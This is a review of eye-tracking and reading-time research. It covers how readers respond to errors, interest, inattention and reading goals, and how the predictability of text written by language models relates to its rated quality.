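Sans Forgetica, a font with slanted letters and gaps in the strokes, also failed to improve memory when tested. A team at RMIT University in Australia designed it for that purpose and released it in 2018. Taylor, Sanson and colleagues (2020) tested it on 882 people in *Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties*. People found it harder to read than Arial, but it did not help them remember educational passages, and it made them worse at remembering pairs of words.

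The original results could have been partly luck, especially in an experiment with only 28 people. Some combination of font, reader and task may still produce a benefit, but writers have no reason to look for it when the average effect across thousands of people is so close to zero.

### Effort on ideas and effort on decoding

The fonts and the heart text probably had different effects because they made readers think about different things. Working out which letter has a gap in it teaches readers nothing about the subject, whereas filling a gap in an explanation makes them work out why one thing leads to another. The effort of decoding, or recognising the words, should therefore be worth reducing almost everywhere, but effort spent on ideas may be worth keeping for readers who can benefit from it.

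Eye movements separate the two kinds of effort to some extent. In the study of story recall, people who retold stories well tended to have shorter individual fixations but longer total reading times. They apparently recognised words quickly and spent the extra time on other parts of reading. Mézière and colleagues also compared people's reading before and after they learned that they would have to retell each story. Expecting to retell it made them read about 14% more slowly. Their first-pass time on each word rose by only about 3%, while their total reading time rose by about 9%, so much of the extra effort went into rereading. The words had not become harder to recognise, but someone comparing only the reading times might have concluded that the stories in the second condition were worse.

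Where readers spend their time also matters. Mézière's team describe a 2002 study in which Hyönä and colleagues sorted university students by how they read factual texts. One group of 11 read slowly from beginning to end and seldom looked back. Another group of seven also read slowly but returned to the headings. Of all the groups, the first tended to write the poorest summaries and the second the best. The groups are small, and better students may have known that headings are useful. But reading speed alone would barely have distinguished the two groups.

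However, first-pass time and rereading do not neatly separate the effort of decoding words from the effort of understanding ideas. Gruteke Klein and colleagues mention an eye-tracking experiment with second-language readers in which simplification increased first-pass time and reduced rereading. If first-pass time measured only decoding, simpler words should have shortened it. Perhaps the simplified text let readers work out the meaning as they went along instead of having to go back for it. Readers also reread some sentences because the wording misled them, and that rereading teaches them nothing about the subject.

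To find out whether a slow passage is worth the extra reading time, an editor can compare it with a faster draft in the same font, using readers whose knowledge of the subject is known and questions that require them to connect ideas. If readers of the faster draft answer equally well, the extra effort was probably wasted. If they can only repeat that the heart becomes larger, while readers of the slower draft can explain why, the faster draft is missing something useful.

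## Do readers slow down at errors and false statements?

Readers slow down a lot at errors they notice, but they miss many errors and hardly slow down at those. They can even overlook a word that contradicts something they know. A plausible falsehood on a subject they know nothing about shouldn't slow them at all.

### Repeated words

*Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?* (Huang and Staub, 2021) describes a 2019 experiment in which Staub, Dodge and Cohen tracked the eye movements of 51 students. The students read sentences such as "Amanda jumped off the the swing and landed on her feet". Other versions repeated the noun ("swing swing"), left out "the", or had no mistake. After each sentence, they answered the question "Was there anything wrong with that sentence?" They also read twice as many unrelated sentences followed by comprehension questions,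 which discouraged them from treating the task as proofreading.

The students noticed 90% of the repeated nouns and 67% of the missing "the"s, but only 46% of the repeated "the"s. They objected to 3% of the correct sentences. The students knew that some sentences contained mistakes, so people reading normally may notice fewer errors.

Readers miss a repeated "the" partly because their eyes often skip short words. When students looked at only one copy of "the", they noticed the repetition about 40% of the time. But when they looked at both copies, they still noticed it only 66% of the time. They noticed repeated nouns about 90% of the time, whether they had looked at one copy or both.

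When students missed a repeated "the", their fixations and regressions did not differ significantly from those of students reading a correct sentence. When they noticed the repetition, they spent longer on both copies of the word.

Readers can miss such mistakes even when they read slowly. In a small follow-up, 17 children aged seven and eight read the same sentences very slowly and seldom skipped the critical words. They reported a problem in 18% of the sentences with a repeated "the", about the same as for correct sentences (17%). But they noticed 70% of the repeated nouns.

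### Swapped words

Readers are better at noticing when two neighbouring words have been swapped, as in "The boy on sat the school bus". Huang and Staub (2021) tested this in two experiments, reported in *Using eye tracking to investigate failure to notice word transpositions in reading*. In the first, 50 people judged as quickly as they could whether each sentence was good English, and missed 13% of the swaps. In the second, 63 people read mainly for comprehension, as in the experiment with "the the", and missed 14%. Participants in both experiments also wrongly rejected 7–8% of the correct sentences.

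The sentence about the boy first becomes ungrammatical at "sat". In the first experiment, go-past time on the word in that position averaged about 388 ms when people noticed the swap, 314 ms when they missed it, and 310 ms when the same word appeared in a correct sentence. Missed swaps added only about 4 ms, which could easily be due to chance.

In the first experiment, people spent about 41 ms longer in total on the first of the two swapped words, even when they said the sentence was fine, and they looked back at it more often. The extra time did not recur in the second experiment, but small differences in how often people looked back did. Missed swaps may therefore have a slight effect on eye movements, but an editor could not detect it from just a few readers.

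### Verbs that don't match their subjects

The sentence "The editor of the magazines are reviewing the articles" has a singular subject and a plural verb. Many readers miss the error because the plural noun "magazines" comes just before the verb. Staub, Wolf and Dillon (2026), in *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected*, tested 146 students on 40 such sentences. Each student read half of them with the error and half in a correct version that began "The editors of the magazines are".

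In the first experiment, students rejected 22% of the sentences with the error and 8.5% of the correct ones. Most of them knew the rule, though. When the researchers showed 28 of them one of the incorrect sentences on paper and asked whether it was grammatical, 20 said it wasn't and explained why.

The second experiment added some obvious errors, such as "The driveway were slick". Students now rejected 36% of the sentences about editors and the like, but they also rejected more of the correct versions than before (12.5%). They had apparently become more willing to reject any sentence.

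The table shows how often adults noticed each error when they were reading mainly for comprehension.

| Error | Example | Noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated noun | "jumped off the swing swing" | 90% |
| Neighbouring words swapped | "The boy on sat" | 86% |
| Wrong verb after a simple subject | "The driveway were slick" | 82% |
| Missing "the" | "jumped off swing" | 67% |
| Repeated "the" | "jumped off the the swing" | 46% |
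| Wrong verb after a misleading noun | "The editor of the magazines are" | 22–36% |

Students who noticed the wrong verb after a misleading noun took about 750–790 ms longer to read the whole sentence than those who missed it, mostly because they went back and reread. Students who missed it took no longer to read the sentence than students given the correct version, although they spent about 31 ms more in total on the verb and the word after it.

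Surprisal could explain those 31 ms. On average across the sentences, a verb like "are" has about 3.1 bits more surprisal after "The editor of the magazines" than after "The editors of the magazines". Staub and colleagues used the experiment's ordinary sentences to estimate how much surprisal slows reading. Each bit added 8.0 ms to total reading time on the word itself and 4.6 ms on the next word. At those rates, 3.1 bits should add about 25 ms on the verb and 14 ms on the next word. The estimates are too uncertain to show that surprisal accounts for the whole delay, but nothing suggests that a grammatical error adds a further delay when the reader has missed it.

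As in Timkey and colleagues' garden-path experiment, surprisal predicts the delay fairly well only when nothing sends readers back.

An average can hide the difference between readers who notice an error and readers who miss it. If 22% of readers take about 750 ms longer and the rest take no longer, the average delay is about 160 ms, though almost no reader slows by that amount. In the second experiment, the average would rise to about 280 ms for the same sentences because more readers objected to them. The average delay therefore depends partly on how suspicious the readers are.

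*Not all grammar errors are equally noticed* points out that most eye-tracking studies of ungrammatical sentences never asked people whether they had noticed the errors. It tested mistakes that occur in everyday writing by asking people to underline the errors they saw, and found that they noticed some types much more than others.

These studies can't settle whether noticing an error causes the disruption. Readers may instead fail to fit the verb into the sentence, which makes them both look back and notice the error. An unnoticed error may also take some mental work that doesn't affect eye movements.

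### Reading what the writer meant

One explanation for these oversights is that readers try to work out what the writer intended and not just what is on the page. In this account, known as the noisy-channel theory, readers allow for the possibility that a writer has made a slip or that they have misread something. The theory expresses this with Bayes' rule:

P(intended sentence | sentence seen) ∝ P(intended sentence) × P(sentence seen | intended sentence)

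Readers should favour an interpretation if a writer is likely to have meant it and a likely mistake would have turned it into the text on the page.

In 2013 Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi tested how people interpret sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter". People often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle, as if the writer had left out "to". They were much less likely to interpret "The mother gave the daughter to the candle" the same way, which would require ignoring the "to" as an extra word.

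Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose that writers are 1,000 times as likely to mean that the daughter got the candle as that the candle got the daughter. Suppose also that they accidentally leave out "to" once in 200 times but add it only once in 10,000. For the sentence without "to", the odds are 1,000 × 1/200, or 5 to 1, that the writer meant the sensible version. For the sentence with the extra "to", they are 1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 to 10, so the reader should take the sentence literally.

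Readers can also see a word twice when it is printed only once. They often recognise "the" while looking at the word before it, and then look at it anyway. Seeing "the" twice is therefore weak evidence that it is printed twice. This seldom happens with a longer noun such as "swing", so readers have less reason to doubt that a noun is repeated. This could explain why people miss so many repeated "the"s even after looking at both. The children may have been even quicker to assume the mistake was their own, because they were inexperienced readers.

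The theory also predicts that people will correct fewer sentences if they expect odd ones. Gibson's team found this when they made more of the other sentences in the experiment implausible. The rise in rejections when Staub's team added obvious errors fits the prediction too.

However, the theory assumes that readers perceive an error before they correct it. That should take time, yet missed errors have surprisingly little effect on eye movements. Huang and Staub's review suggests that readers sometimes hold two words in mind briefly before fitting either into the sentence. Someone reading "The boy on sat the school bus" could then consider both orders and choose "sat on" before the wrong order disrupted their reading.

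Staub, McMurray and Wickett (2024), in *Perceptual inference corrects function word errors in reading*, extended the finding to other short words, such as "of" and "to", and again found no disruption when readers missed the error. *Spanish Readers Skip Articles Regardless of Gender and Number Agreement* raises the possibility that readers correct a mismatched Spanish article similarly fast, which would explain why the mismatch may not affect where their eyes go. If so, a lack of reaction would not mean that the reader had ignored the article.

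It is less clear how much of the sentence readers use when they make these corrections. Huang and Staub, in *Readers do not strongly rely on full-context information*, tested whether people miss more swaps when the intended sentence is more probable. Their results suggest that readers may rely more on which words usually occur next to each other, which would be simpler than fully working out what the writer probably meant.

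### The Moses illusion

Readers also overlook errors in grammatical sentences. When people hear the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most answer "two", although they know that Noah built the Ark. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. In another example, nearly 90% of people said that a man can marry his widow's sister, although a man who has a widow is dead.

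*Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) found that people more easily miss a wrong word when its meaning is close to that of the right one. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received instructions from God, so "Moses" fits the subject of the question, while "Napoleon" would probably stand out.

Bohan (2007), in *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies*, investigated whether readers' eye movements change at such errors when the readers don't notice them. In an experiment that Bohan and Anthony Sanford published in 2008, 28 students read 22 short stories. In one story, about a hijacked plane, the version with the error said that the authorities "negotiated with the scared and desperate hostages". The correct version used "communicated" instead of "negotiated".

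Bohan told the students to read for comprehension but to knock on the table if they noticed a word that didn't belong. A quiz afterwards showed that they all knew the relevant facts, for example that the authorities negotiate with hijackers, but they had noticed only half of the errors. The table shows averages for the critical word ("hostages" in this story) and for the rest of its sentence.

| Measure | Error noticed | Error missed | No error |
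|---|---|---|---|
| Total reading time on the critical word | 718 ms | 443 ms | 558 ms |
| Go-past time on the rest of the sentence | 1,591 ms | 1,228 ms | 1,263 ms |
| First-pass regressions from the rest of the sentence | 42% | 27% | 21% |

Students who noticed an error mostly showed it just after the critical word, when they went back to reread. Bohan cites a 2007 study by Daneman, Lennertz and Hannon that also found a delayed reaction, in that case to anomalous noun phrases. Readers apparently often start on the next few words before they realise something is wrong.

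When students missed an error, their eye movements on the critical word and afterwards did not differ significantly from those of students reading the correct version. Bohan concluded that the students had only superficially processed the word's meaning. For example, "hostages" suits a story about a hijacking, so students may have accepted it without working out who was negotiating with whom.

### Do unnoticed errors of meaning leave a trace?

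In *Validation of semantic illusions independent of anomaly detection*, however, Cook, Walsh and colleagues (2016) found that a wrong word can cause readers difficulty even when they don't notice it. They tracked people's eyes as they read true/false statements, some of which contained a wrong word that was either close in meaning to the right one, like "Moses" for "Noah", or more distant. Only distant words that people noticed caused difficulty straight away. Both kinds caused difficulty later, whether or not people had noticed them.

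The difference could come from the tasks. People reading a true/false statement have a reason to compare it with what they know, so they may react to a mismatch that they would never consider while following a story. Bohan warned the students about errors, but also told them that their main aim was to answer the comprehension questions correctly.

Bohan's experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest effect. Each student read 11 stories with an error and missed about half of the errors, for a total of only about 155 missed errors. Schotter and Dillon recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition, and the two experiments on agreement errors together had about 2,100 missed errors.

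Bohan calculated that the experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect of missed errors, but assumed that this effect would be as large as the one for noticed errors. Noticed errors added 328 ms to go-past time on the rest of the sentence. The standard error of the difference between missed errors and correct versions was 94 ms, so only a difference of about 190 ms or more would have been statistically significant. Students were 35 ms faster on average after missing an error, but the data are still compatible with a true delay of 100 ms. Other experiments in Bohan's thesis found some signs, in eye movements and electrical brain activity, that people register errors they don't report, but Bohan describes these signs as weak and in need of replication.

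People may also feel a vague doubt without being able to name the mistake. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* found that people's confidence drops on questions like the one about Moses, even when they have little time to think. A reader with such a doubt might well slow down and still tell the researcher that nothing was wrong. Bohan's students had to explain each error they reported, so a student who was merely uneasy would have counted as having missed the error.

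It is therefore still unclear whether errors of meaning slow readers down when they go unnoticed. The 2016 result makes some delayed effect plausible, at least when people are judging whether statements are true. The larger experiments make such an effect much less plausible for errors of grammar.

### Checking a text against what one knows

Psychologists call it *validation* when readers compare a text with what they know or believe. *More than true or false* describes validation as a routine part of comprehension that happens without readers intending to check facts. Readers use whatever knowledge is accessible at the time, their understanding of the text so far, and their prior beliefs.

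One influential account, the RI-Val model, divides the process into three steps, which *Validation of illustrated texts* summarises. Applied to the question about Moses, they would work as follows:

1. The words "animals" and "Ark" bring related information to mind, such as the story of the Flood.
2. The reader links Moses to that story because they have features in common.
3. The reader compares this link with what they remember. Moses shares enough features with Noah to pass a quick check, and the reader may not examine exactly who did what.

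The model explains how people can miss an error even when they know the right answer. It also implies that validation depends entirely on what the reader knows or believes. If nothing in memory conflicts with a statement, readers have no reason to slow down at it, whether it is true or false.

Suppose an article says a bridge in a distant town opened in 1931, when it really opened in 1934. An engineer who worked on the bridge might stop at the date. Other readers will have nothing to compare it with, and the two dates have the same length and about the same surprisal, so these readers' eye movements should be the same for both. If the article said a steel bridge opened there in 1391, many more people would notice, because they know roughly when engineers began to build steel bridges.

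The same reasoning applies to true statements that contradict a reader's beliefs. Someone who believes that lightning never strikes the same place twice may slow down when they read that it often does, but the extra time would reflect their own mistake rather than the writer's.

*Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (Wong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that readers put more effort into an accurate statement when it conflicts with what they have just read. The 74 participants read pairs of short news articles. The first might say that someone had started a fire deliberately. In some pairs, the second then said that investigators had concluded that lightning caused it. Participants put more effort into reading the correction than into reading a second article that left the original cause unchallenged.

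Participants read faster overall when the correction reminded them of the original claim. The reminder made the second article longer, but it may have helped them see how the two explanations were related.

Some studies have found that people look longer at fake news than at real news and make more regressions. Wong and colleagues advise caution in taking this as evidence that readers can sense falsehood. Most eye-tracking studies of misinformation have used broad measures such as total viewing time, which cannot be used to identify the words that caused the difference. Many also mixed text with images. Fake stories may take longer to read because they are implausible, badly written or sensational, so a dull, well-written falsehood might not have the same effect.

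For text written by language models, the closest evidence comes from brain recordings. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) recorded the brain activity of 27 people with scalp electrodes as they viewed model-written text. Some of the text contained hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements presented as fact. Brain responses to hallucinated words differed from responses to other words only when people correctly recognised the hallucination. The researchers could also predict from the recordings whether a sentence contained a hallucination, but reliably only when the person had recognised it.

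The study had only 27 participants, so it could have missed a weak response to unrecognised hallucinations. But the result agrees with most of the eye-tracking evidence. It matters because models can produce false statements that are fluent and fit their context well. Readers get few clues that such statements are false, so a reward for low reading effort would do little to discourage them.

Reading times are therefore much better at revealing spelling errors than factual errors. If a newspaper prints "The minister will resign on Tuseday", many readers will slow down at the misspelling. Correcting it will make the sentence easier to read, but if the minister is resigning on Thursday, the sentence will still be false, and only readers who know the minister's plans will have reason to stop at "Tuesday".

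## Can reading time tell interest from difficulty or inattention?

A long reading time doesn't show why someone read slowly. People spend longer on passages they enjoy and on ones they find difficult, and sometimes they slow down because they are thinking about something else or looking for spelling mistakes. The reader's goal is the easiest of these causes to detect, while interest and inattention are much harder. A program can use eye movements to tell about 90% of the time whether someone is reading a news paragraph for general understanding or to answer a particular question.

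### Interest

Interest may slow reading on some measures and speed it up on others. In *Situational Enjoyment Influences Gaze Behaviour during Reading*, 76 adults read 40 book synopses, rated their enjoyment and answered comprehension questions. They also chose whether to wait to see each book's cover, a second sign of their interest. When people enjoyed a synopsis more than they usually did, they spent longer on it overall and made more regressions, but they skipped more words and were faster on early measures. They also understood these synopses better.

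The early measures suggest that the most enjoyable synopses were not the hardest, although an editor who had only the passage times and regressions might conclude that they were. Readers usually skip fewer words in difficult text and fixate longer on the rest, but their early reading of the enjoyable synopses was fast. However, this pattern appeared only when the researchers compared each reader's responses to different synopses. Compared with other readers, those who enjoyed the synopses more spent longer on both individual words and whole passages. The researchers also measured enjoyment without manipulating it, so readers may have enjoyed some synopses because they were easy to follow. That ease could explain the fast early reading without any effect of interest.

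The pattern was different for a novel, where more immersed readers skipped fewer words and their first-pass times were no shorter overall. In *Do eye movements reflect readers' thoughts during reading?*, Mézière, Kaakinen and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 56 Finnish speakers as they read excerpts from a translated novel by Siri Hustvedt. After 30 of the paragraphs, the readers answered 13 questions about what they had just been thinking. The researchers combined the answers into several scores, including one for immersion, which was high when a reader's thoughts were vivid, detailed and about the story. Enjoying a synopsis and being absorbed in a novel are different experiences, so both results may be right, but together they rule out any simple relationship between interest and skipping.

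Readers may also linger over words they like. Mézière and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Lei and colleagues in which more immersed readers had longer first-pass times on emotionally positive words, but not on negative or neutral ones. But in a 2021 study by Eekhof and colleagues, word length had less effect on the first-pass times of more immersed readers, which fits the idea that immersion makes reading more efficient.

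Lei's result concerns emotional words, but something similar could happen with striking literary language. In "The minister's apology was a wet umbrella", one reader might pause on "umbrella" because they are puzzled, and another because they are enjoying the image. Changing the ending to "was unconvincing" would probably help both read the sentence faster, but it would remove the image the second reader enjoyed.

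Details added to make a text more interesting can slow readers without interesting them. Psychologists call entertaining but irrelevant additions *seductive details*, such as an anecdote about a golfer's lucky escape in an explanation of how lightning forms. In a doctoral thesis, Turgeon (2019) found that such additions increased students' processing time. Students also read the essential sentences faster when those sentences appeared alone, so reading the extra words did not account for all of the added time. Turgeon concluded that irrelevant additions may not make students more interested. A longer reading time is therefore not evidence that an anecdote interested readers.

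### Inattention

Reichle, Reineberg and Schooler (2010), in *Eye Movements During Mindless Reading*, studied how readers' eyes move when their minds wander. Four students read the whole of Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility* in front of an eye tracker, which took each of them 12 to 15 hours. They pressed a key whenever they noticed that their minds had wandered, and every few minutes the computer asked whether they had been paying attention. In total, the students caught themselves 90 times and reported mind-wandering at 53 of the 606 prompts.

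The researchers compared eye movements before these reports with those before prompts at which students said they had been reading normally. First-pass and total reading times were longer in the 10 seconds to two minutes before students caught themselves. The increase was less consistent when a prompt caught them. In the last 2.5 seconds before students caught themselves, they fixated fewer words, made fewer regressions and looked away from the text more often.

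Longer fixations alone can't distinguish a wandering mind from a hard text. A more promising sign is the word-frequency effect, the tendency to spend longer on rare words than on common ones. To produce this effect, readers have to be processing the words. Here are some made-up first-pass times for a passage in which half the words are common and half are rare:

| State of the reader | Common words | Rare words | Average |
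|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, easy text | 220 ms | 260 ms | 240 ms |
| Attentive, hard text | 235 ms | 305 ms | 270 ms |
| Mind wandering | 265 ms | 275 ms | 270 ms |

The hard text and the wandering mind produce the same average, but only the attentive reader spends much longer on the rare words.

Reichle and colleagues found roughly this pattern just before the students reported mind-wandering. In the last 2.5 to 10 seconds before a report, word frequency mostly had no significant effect on reading times, although it usually did in normal reading. But the researchers had about six to ten times as many stretches of normal reading to analyse, so they could detect a much smaller effect there.

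The frequency effect did not shrink in the 30 seconds before students reported mind-wandering. By the published estimates, first-pass time on a word 100 times as common as another was about 15 ms shorter in normal reading and about 18 ms shorter before these reports. The students may still have been paying attention for part of those 30 seconds, and it is hard to generalise from four people.

Later studies have given inconsistent results. Steindorf and Rummel (2019), in *Do your eyes give you away?*, reviewed five earlier studies and found that they disagreed even about the direction of some effects. For example, one found fewer fixations during mind-wandering and another found more. Steindorf and Rummel then ran a larger experiment, with usable data from 107 people who read two chapters by the neurologist Oliver Sacks in German. They placed each of ten prompts just after a sentence chosen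 in advance, so they could compare attentive and inattentive reading of the same words.

When people's thoughts were unrelated to the text, their first fixations averaged 206 ms and they spent 9.9 seconds on each sentence, compared with 198 ms and 9.5 seconds when their thoughts were on the text. These differences are too small to identify inattention in one reader. Leaving aside thoughts that the text itself had triggered, people were off task at about 26% of the prompts. In the fitted model, the chance that someone's mind was wandering rises only to about 31% when their first fixations on a sentence are 32 ms longer than average.

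Five of the chosen sentences contained a rare target word and five a common one of similar length. The effect of word frequency on first-pass time, total reading time and the number of fixations on the word looked smaller during mind-wandering, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the number of fixations. People's minds also wandered more as the session went on, so researchers who always show one text last could mistake inattention for a fault in that text.

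Mézière, Hautala and colleagues (2025), in *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading*, combined results from 16 datasets. On average, mind-wandering had almost no effect on first-pass reading time (0.02 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.16). Only two of the 11 measures changed reliably, with readers skipping more words and making fewer fixations per word when their minds were wandering.

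The evidence on fixations per word is weaker than it looks because it comes from only four datasets. In two of them, experts used the eye movements themselves to judge whether a child's mind was wandering. In a third, readers counted as inattentive when they overlooked an error. The skipping result includes these three datasets but also draws on four others.

Mézière, Hautala and colleagues then examined skipping in the recordings from the 56 novel readers. Mind-wandering weakened the effects of word length and word frequency on skipping. According to the fitted model, people skipped ten-letter words about 2% of the time when attentive and 3% when their minds wandered, compared with 25% and 27% for five-letter words. When their minds wandered, they were also less likely to go back to a long word they had skipped.

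Gruteke Klein and colleagues treat more skipping and fewer regressions as signs that a text is easier to read. This is reasonable if people are paying attention, but people who stop following a dull paragraph could also skip more and regress less, making the text seem easier than it is.

A weak frequency effect alone can't distinguish mind-wandering from immersion either, because immersion also seems to weaken the effect. In the novel data, low-frequency words took about 100 ms longer than medium-frequency ones when immersion was low. When immersion was high, the difference between the rarest and most common words was only about 50 ms. Skipping might distinguish the two states, since it fell with immersion and rose with mind-wandering.

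Even that distinction depends on how researchers define mind-wandering. When Mézière, Hautala and colleagues classified the novel readers by a single question about whether their attention was on the task, they found the changes in skipping. When Mézière, Kaakinen and colleagues used a score based on all 13 questions, mind-wandering had no significant effect on any measure. The first analysis also counted only words that readers never fixated as skipped, while the second included words they passed over at first but came back to later.

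The frequency effect is still more informative than duration, because there is a clear reason to expect inattention to weaken it. But researchers need many words to estimate it, so they can't use it to explain a single long pause. The text may also contribute to inattention, since people's minds wander more when they find a text uninteresting. A paragraph is probably worth revising if many readers stop paying attention at the same place, though a single reader who does so may just be tired.

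### Reading for a purpose

People also read the same words differently depending on what they want to find out. A parent checking a medicine leaflet for a child's dose may skim the side effects and slow down at the dose. Reading times would then suggest that the dose was harder to understand, even if it was clear and the side effects were badly explained.

Half of the native speakers in OneStop knew the question before they read each paragraph, so the data can be used to measure the effect of a goal. In *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements*, Shubi, Hadar and Berzak (2024) tested whether programs that weren't given the question could tell which group a person was in from how they read a single paragraph. The table shows how often the programs were right.

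| Information the program used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 50.0% |
| Reading time per word | 59.0% |
| Eye movements without the text (best program) | 67.3% |
| Eye movements and the text (best program) | 90.3% |

People who knew the question read faster on average, but reading time alone identified them only slightly better than guessing. The program did far better when given the words each reader looked at and the order in which they looked at them. It was still 88.2% accurate when neither the reader nor the paragraph was in its training data, so it was not just recognising particular people.

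Readers who hurried through the text before and after the part containing the answer were the easiest to identify as searching. Yet the program was right 77.6% of the time with only the first 5% of fixations, about 1.5 seconds of reading. Most readers would not have reached the answer by then, so knowing the question must have affected how they read from the start.

These figures come from a test with only two possible goals, each equally common, whereas a website's visitors have many more. Yeari, van den Broek and Oudega (2015) compared people who were reading for entertainment, to give a presentation, or to prepare for one of two kinds of test. Whatever their goal, people initially spent more time reading central information than minor details. The goal mainly affected what they reread. A higher rate of rereading could therefore mean that readers are preparing for an exam.

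Proofreading is especially easy to confuse with difficulty. Strukelj and Niehorster (2018), in *One page of text*, compared ordinary reading with thorough reading, skimming and spell checking. When people checked spelling, they made longer fixations and shorter saccades, skipped fewer words, took longer overall and scored lower on comprehension. A hard text could have all of these effects. But people checking spelling spread their time evenly across the page, whereas readers of a hard text would probably slow down most at the hard parts.

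Skimming can make a flawed text seem easy to read. Strukelj and Niehorster found that people skimmed quickly and at a more even pace than in ordinary reading. In *Eye Movements on Semantic and Orthographic Anomalies While Skimming and Reading*, Montás, Eskenazi and Schotter (2026) found that people reacted most to words that didn't belong when reading for comprehension, less when speed reading, and least when scanning for the topic. If readers show no reaction to an error, they may not have been reading closely enough to notice it.

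An editor comparing two drafts can reduce these problems by giving readers the same task and assigning the drafts at random. Differences in readers' goals or tiredness are then unlikely to explain the result, but people could still read one draft more slowly because it is more interesting. The simplest way to find out is to ask them how interesting they found it.

### Causes and patterns

The table compares the likely causes of an unusual reading time. "Evidence" means at least one study has found the pattern, "mixed" means results conflict or depend on the measure, and "expected" means the pattern is a reasonable guess without a direct test. The patterns for a noticed error come from the experiments on repeated words, grammatical mistakes and the Moses illusion.

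| Cause | Early measures | Late measures | Sensitivity to word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Longer first-pass time, less skipping (evidence) | Longer total time, more regressions (evidence) | Normal or stronger (expected) |
| Interest | Faster with more skipping for enjoyed synopses, less skipping in an absorbing novel (mixed) | More time on the passage, more regressions (evidence from one study) | Weaker when immersed (evidence from one study) |
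| Inattention | More skipping (evidence), little average change in first-pass time (mixed) | Fewer returns to skipped long words (evidence from one study), total time inconsistent (mixed) | Weaker (mixed) |
| Search for an answer | Shorter first-pass time and more skipping away from the answer (expected) | Less time before and after the answer (evidence) | Weaker away from the answer (expected) |
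| A noticed error | Sometimes longer at the error, sometimes unchanged (mixed) | Longer, with more rereading (evidence) | Normal on the surrounding words (expected) |

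## Do readers prefer text that takes less effort?

Readers prefer easier text only up to a point. They dislike text that is very hard to predict, but also text so predictable that it is dull or repetitive. In an eye-tracking study of answers to questions, readers spent slightly less time per word on the preferred answers, but those answers were also much longer. Researchers have used predicted reading times to make reward models, which predict people's preferences, more accurate, but the improvement doesn't show that people prefer text that takes less effort.

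### Why the most probable text is often poor

A decoding method is a rule for choosing each next token (a word or part of a word) from a language model's probabilities. Sampling draws each token at random according to these probabilities. Greedy search always takes the most probable token, while beam search keeps several partial texts at each step and outputs one with a high overall probability. These last two methods therefore tend to produce text with low surprisal, which people should read quickly.

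In 2020, Ari Holtzman and colleagues found that searching for the most probable text often produces dull or extremely repetitive writing. In machine translation, the most probable output is often no text at all, because each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below one. Many researchers had assumed that people would judge more probable text to be better because, as *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) explains, a model trained on human writing should give higher probabilities to text that resembles it.

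In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowdworkers to rate the quality of 100 passages that a language model had written as continuations of short prompts. Ratings rose with probability up to a log probability of about −58, then fell. The table shows three continuations of a prompt about a company's phone menu. The last column assumes natural logarithms and 30 tokens per continuation, the length used in the main experiment.

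| Continuation | Log probability | Typical probability of a token |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | −229 | 1 in 2,100 |
| A sensible sentence about phone calls | −86 | 1 in 18 |
| Mostly a copy of the prompt | −23 | 1 in 2 |

At the peak in quality, the typical token had a probability of about 1 in 7. Fewer than 0.5% of randomly sampled continuations were more probable than this, so sampling seldom produces repetitive text, whereas searching for the most probable text does. Zhang and colleagues also tried favouring highly probable continuations while discarding any that were more probable than those at the peak. This still performed poorly compared with methods that choose one token at a time, so even below the peak, probability was only a rough guide to quality.

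A biased coin shows why the most probable text can be so unlike normal writing. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, because heads is the better guess for every toss. But a typical sequence has only about 60 heads. Each head has 0.74 bits of surprisal and each tail has 1.32, so the all-heads sequence has 74 bits, while the average sequence has 97. Similarly, a text made only of the most probable words has far less surprisal than normal writing.

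Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, proposed that text seems human when its total surprisal is close to the model's entropy, which is the average surprisal of text the model generates. They suggested that text well above this average is hard to process and text well below it is boring and uninformative. They had GPT-2 write stories using several decoding methods, and five people rated each story's fluency and naturalness. The best-rated stories and the human-written ones had surprisal close to the entropy. Stories within one standard deviation of the entropy got higher ratings on average than those outside it.

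The worst-rated stories mostly had too little surprisal, so the experiment gives stronger evidence that readers dislike overly predictable text than that they dislike overly surprising text. Zhang's gibberish is a clear example of overly surprising text. Neither experiment tracked the raters' eye movements, so we can only infer from surprisal that they read the dull text quickly.

### Newer evidence on predictability

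Beam search also did poorly in more recent ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) reports an average of 2.00 for beam search, the lowest of any decoding method, and 3.26 for human writing. Detectors of machine-written text also identified beam search most easily. They did little better than guessing on some settings of contrastive search, another decoding method, yet its text still averaged only 2.30. Across 300 ratings, a detector's confidence that a machine had written a text had almost no correlation with the text's rated quality (0.097, not statistically significant). Avoiding the telltale signs of highly probable text is therefore not enough to make writing good.

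In creative writing, the best level of surprisal may be higher than language models usually produce. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) used a program trained on expert writers' preferences to score story continuations. Among model-written continuations, less predictable ones tended to score slightly higher, with an average correlation of 0.11. In one collection of human-written stories, quality peaked at an intermediate level of predictability for 79% of the models used to measure predictability. The scores came from a program rather than new readers, and a correlation of 0.11 leaves nearly all the variation in quality unexplained.

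Many current models have also been trained with a reward model, which may change the relationship between probability and quality. A probable response from one of them may be better than a probable response from GPT-2. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off* argues that we can't assume the older pattern still holds.

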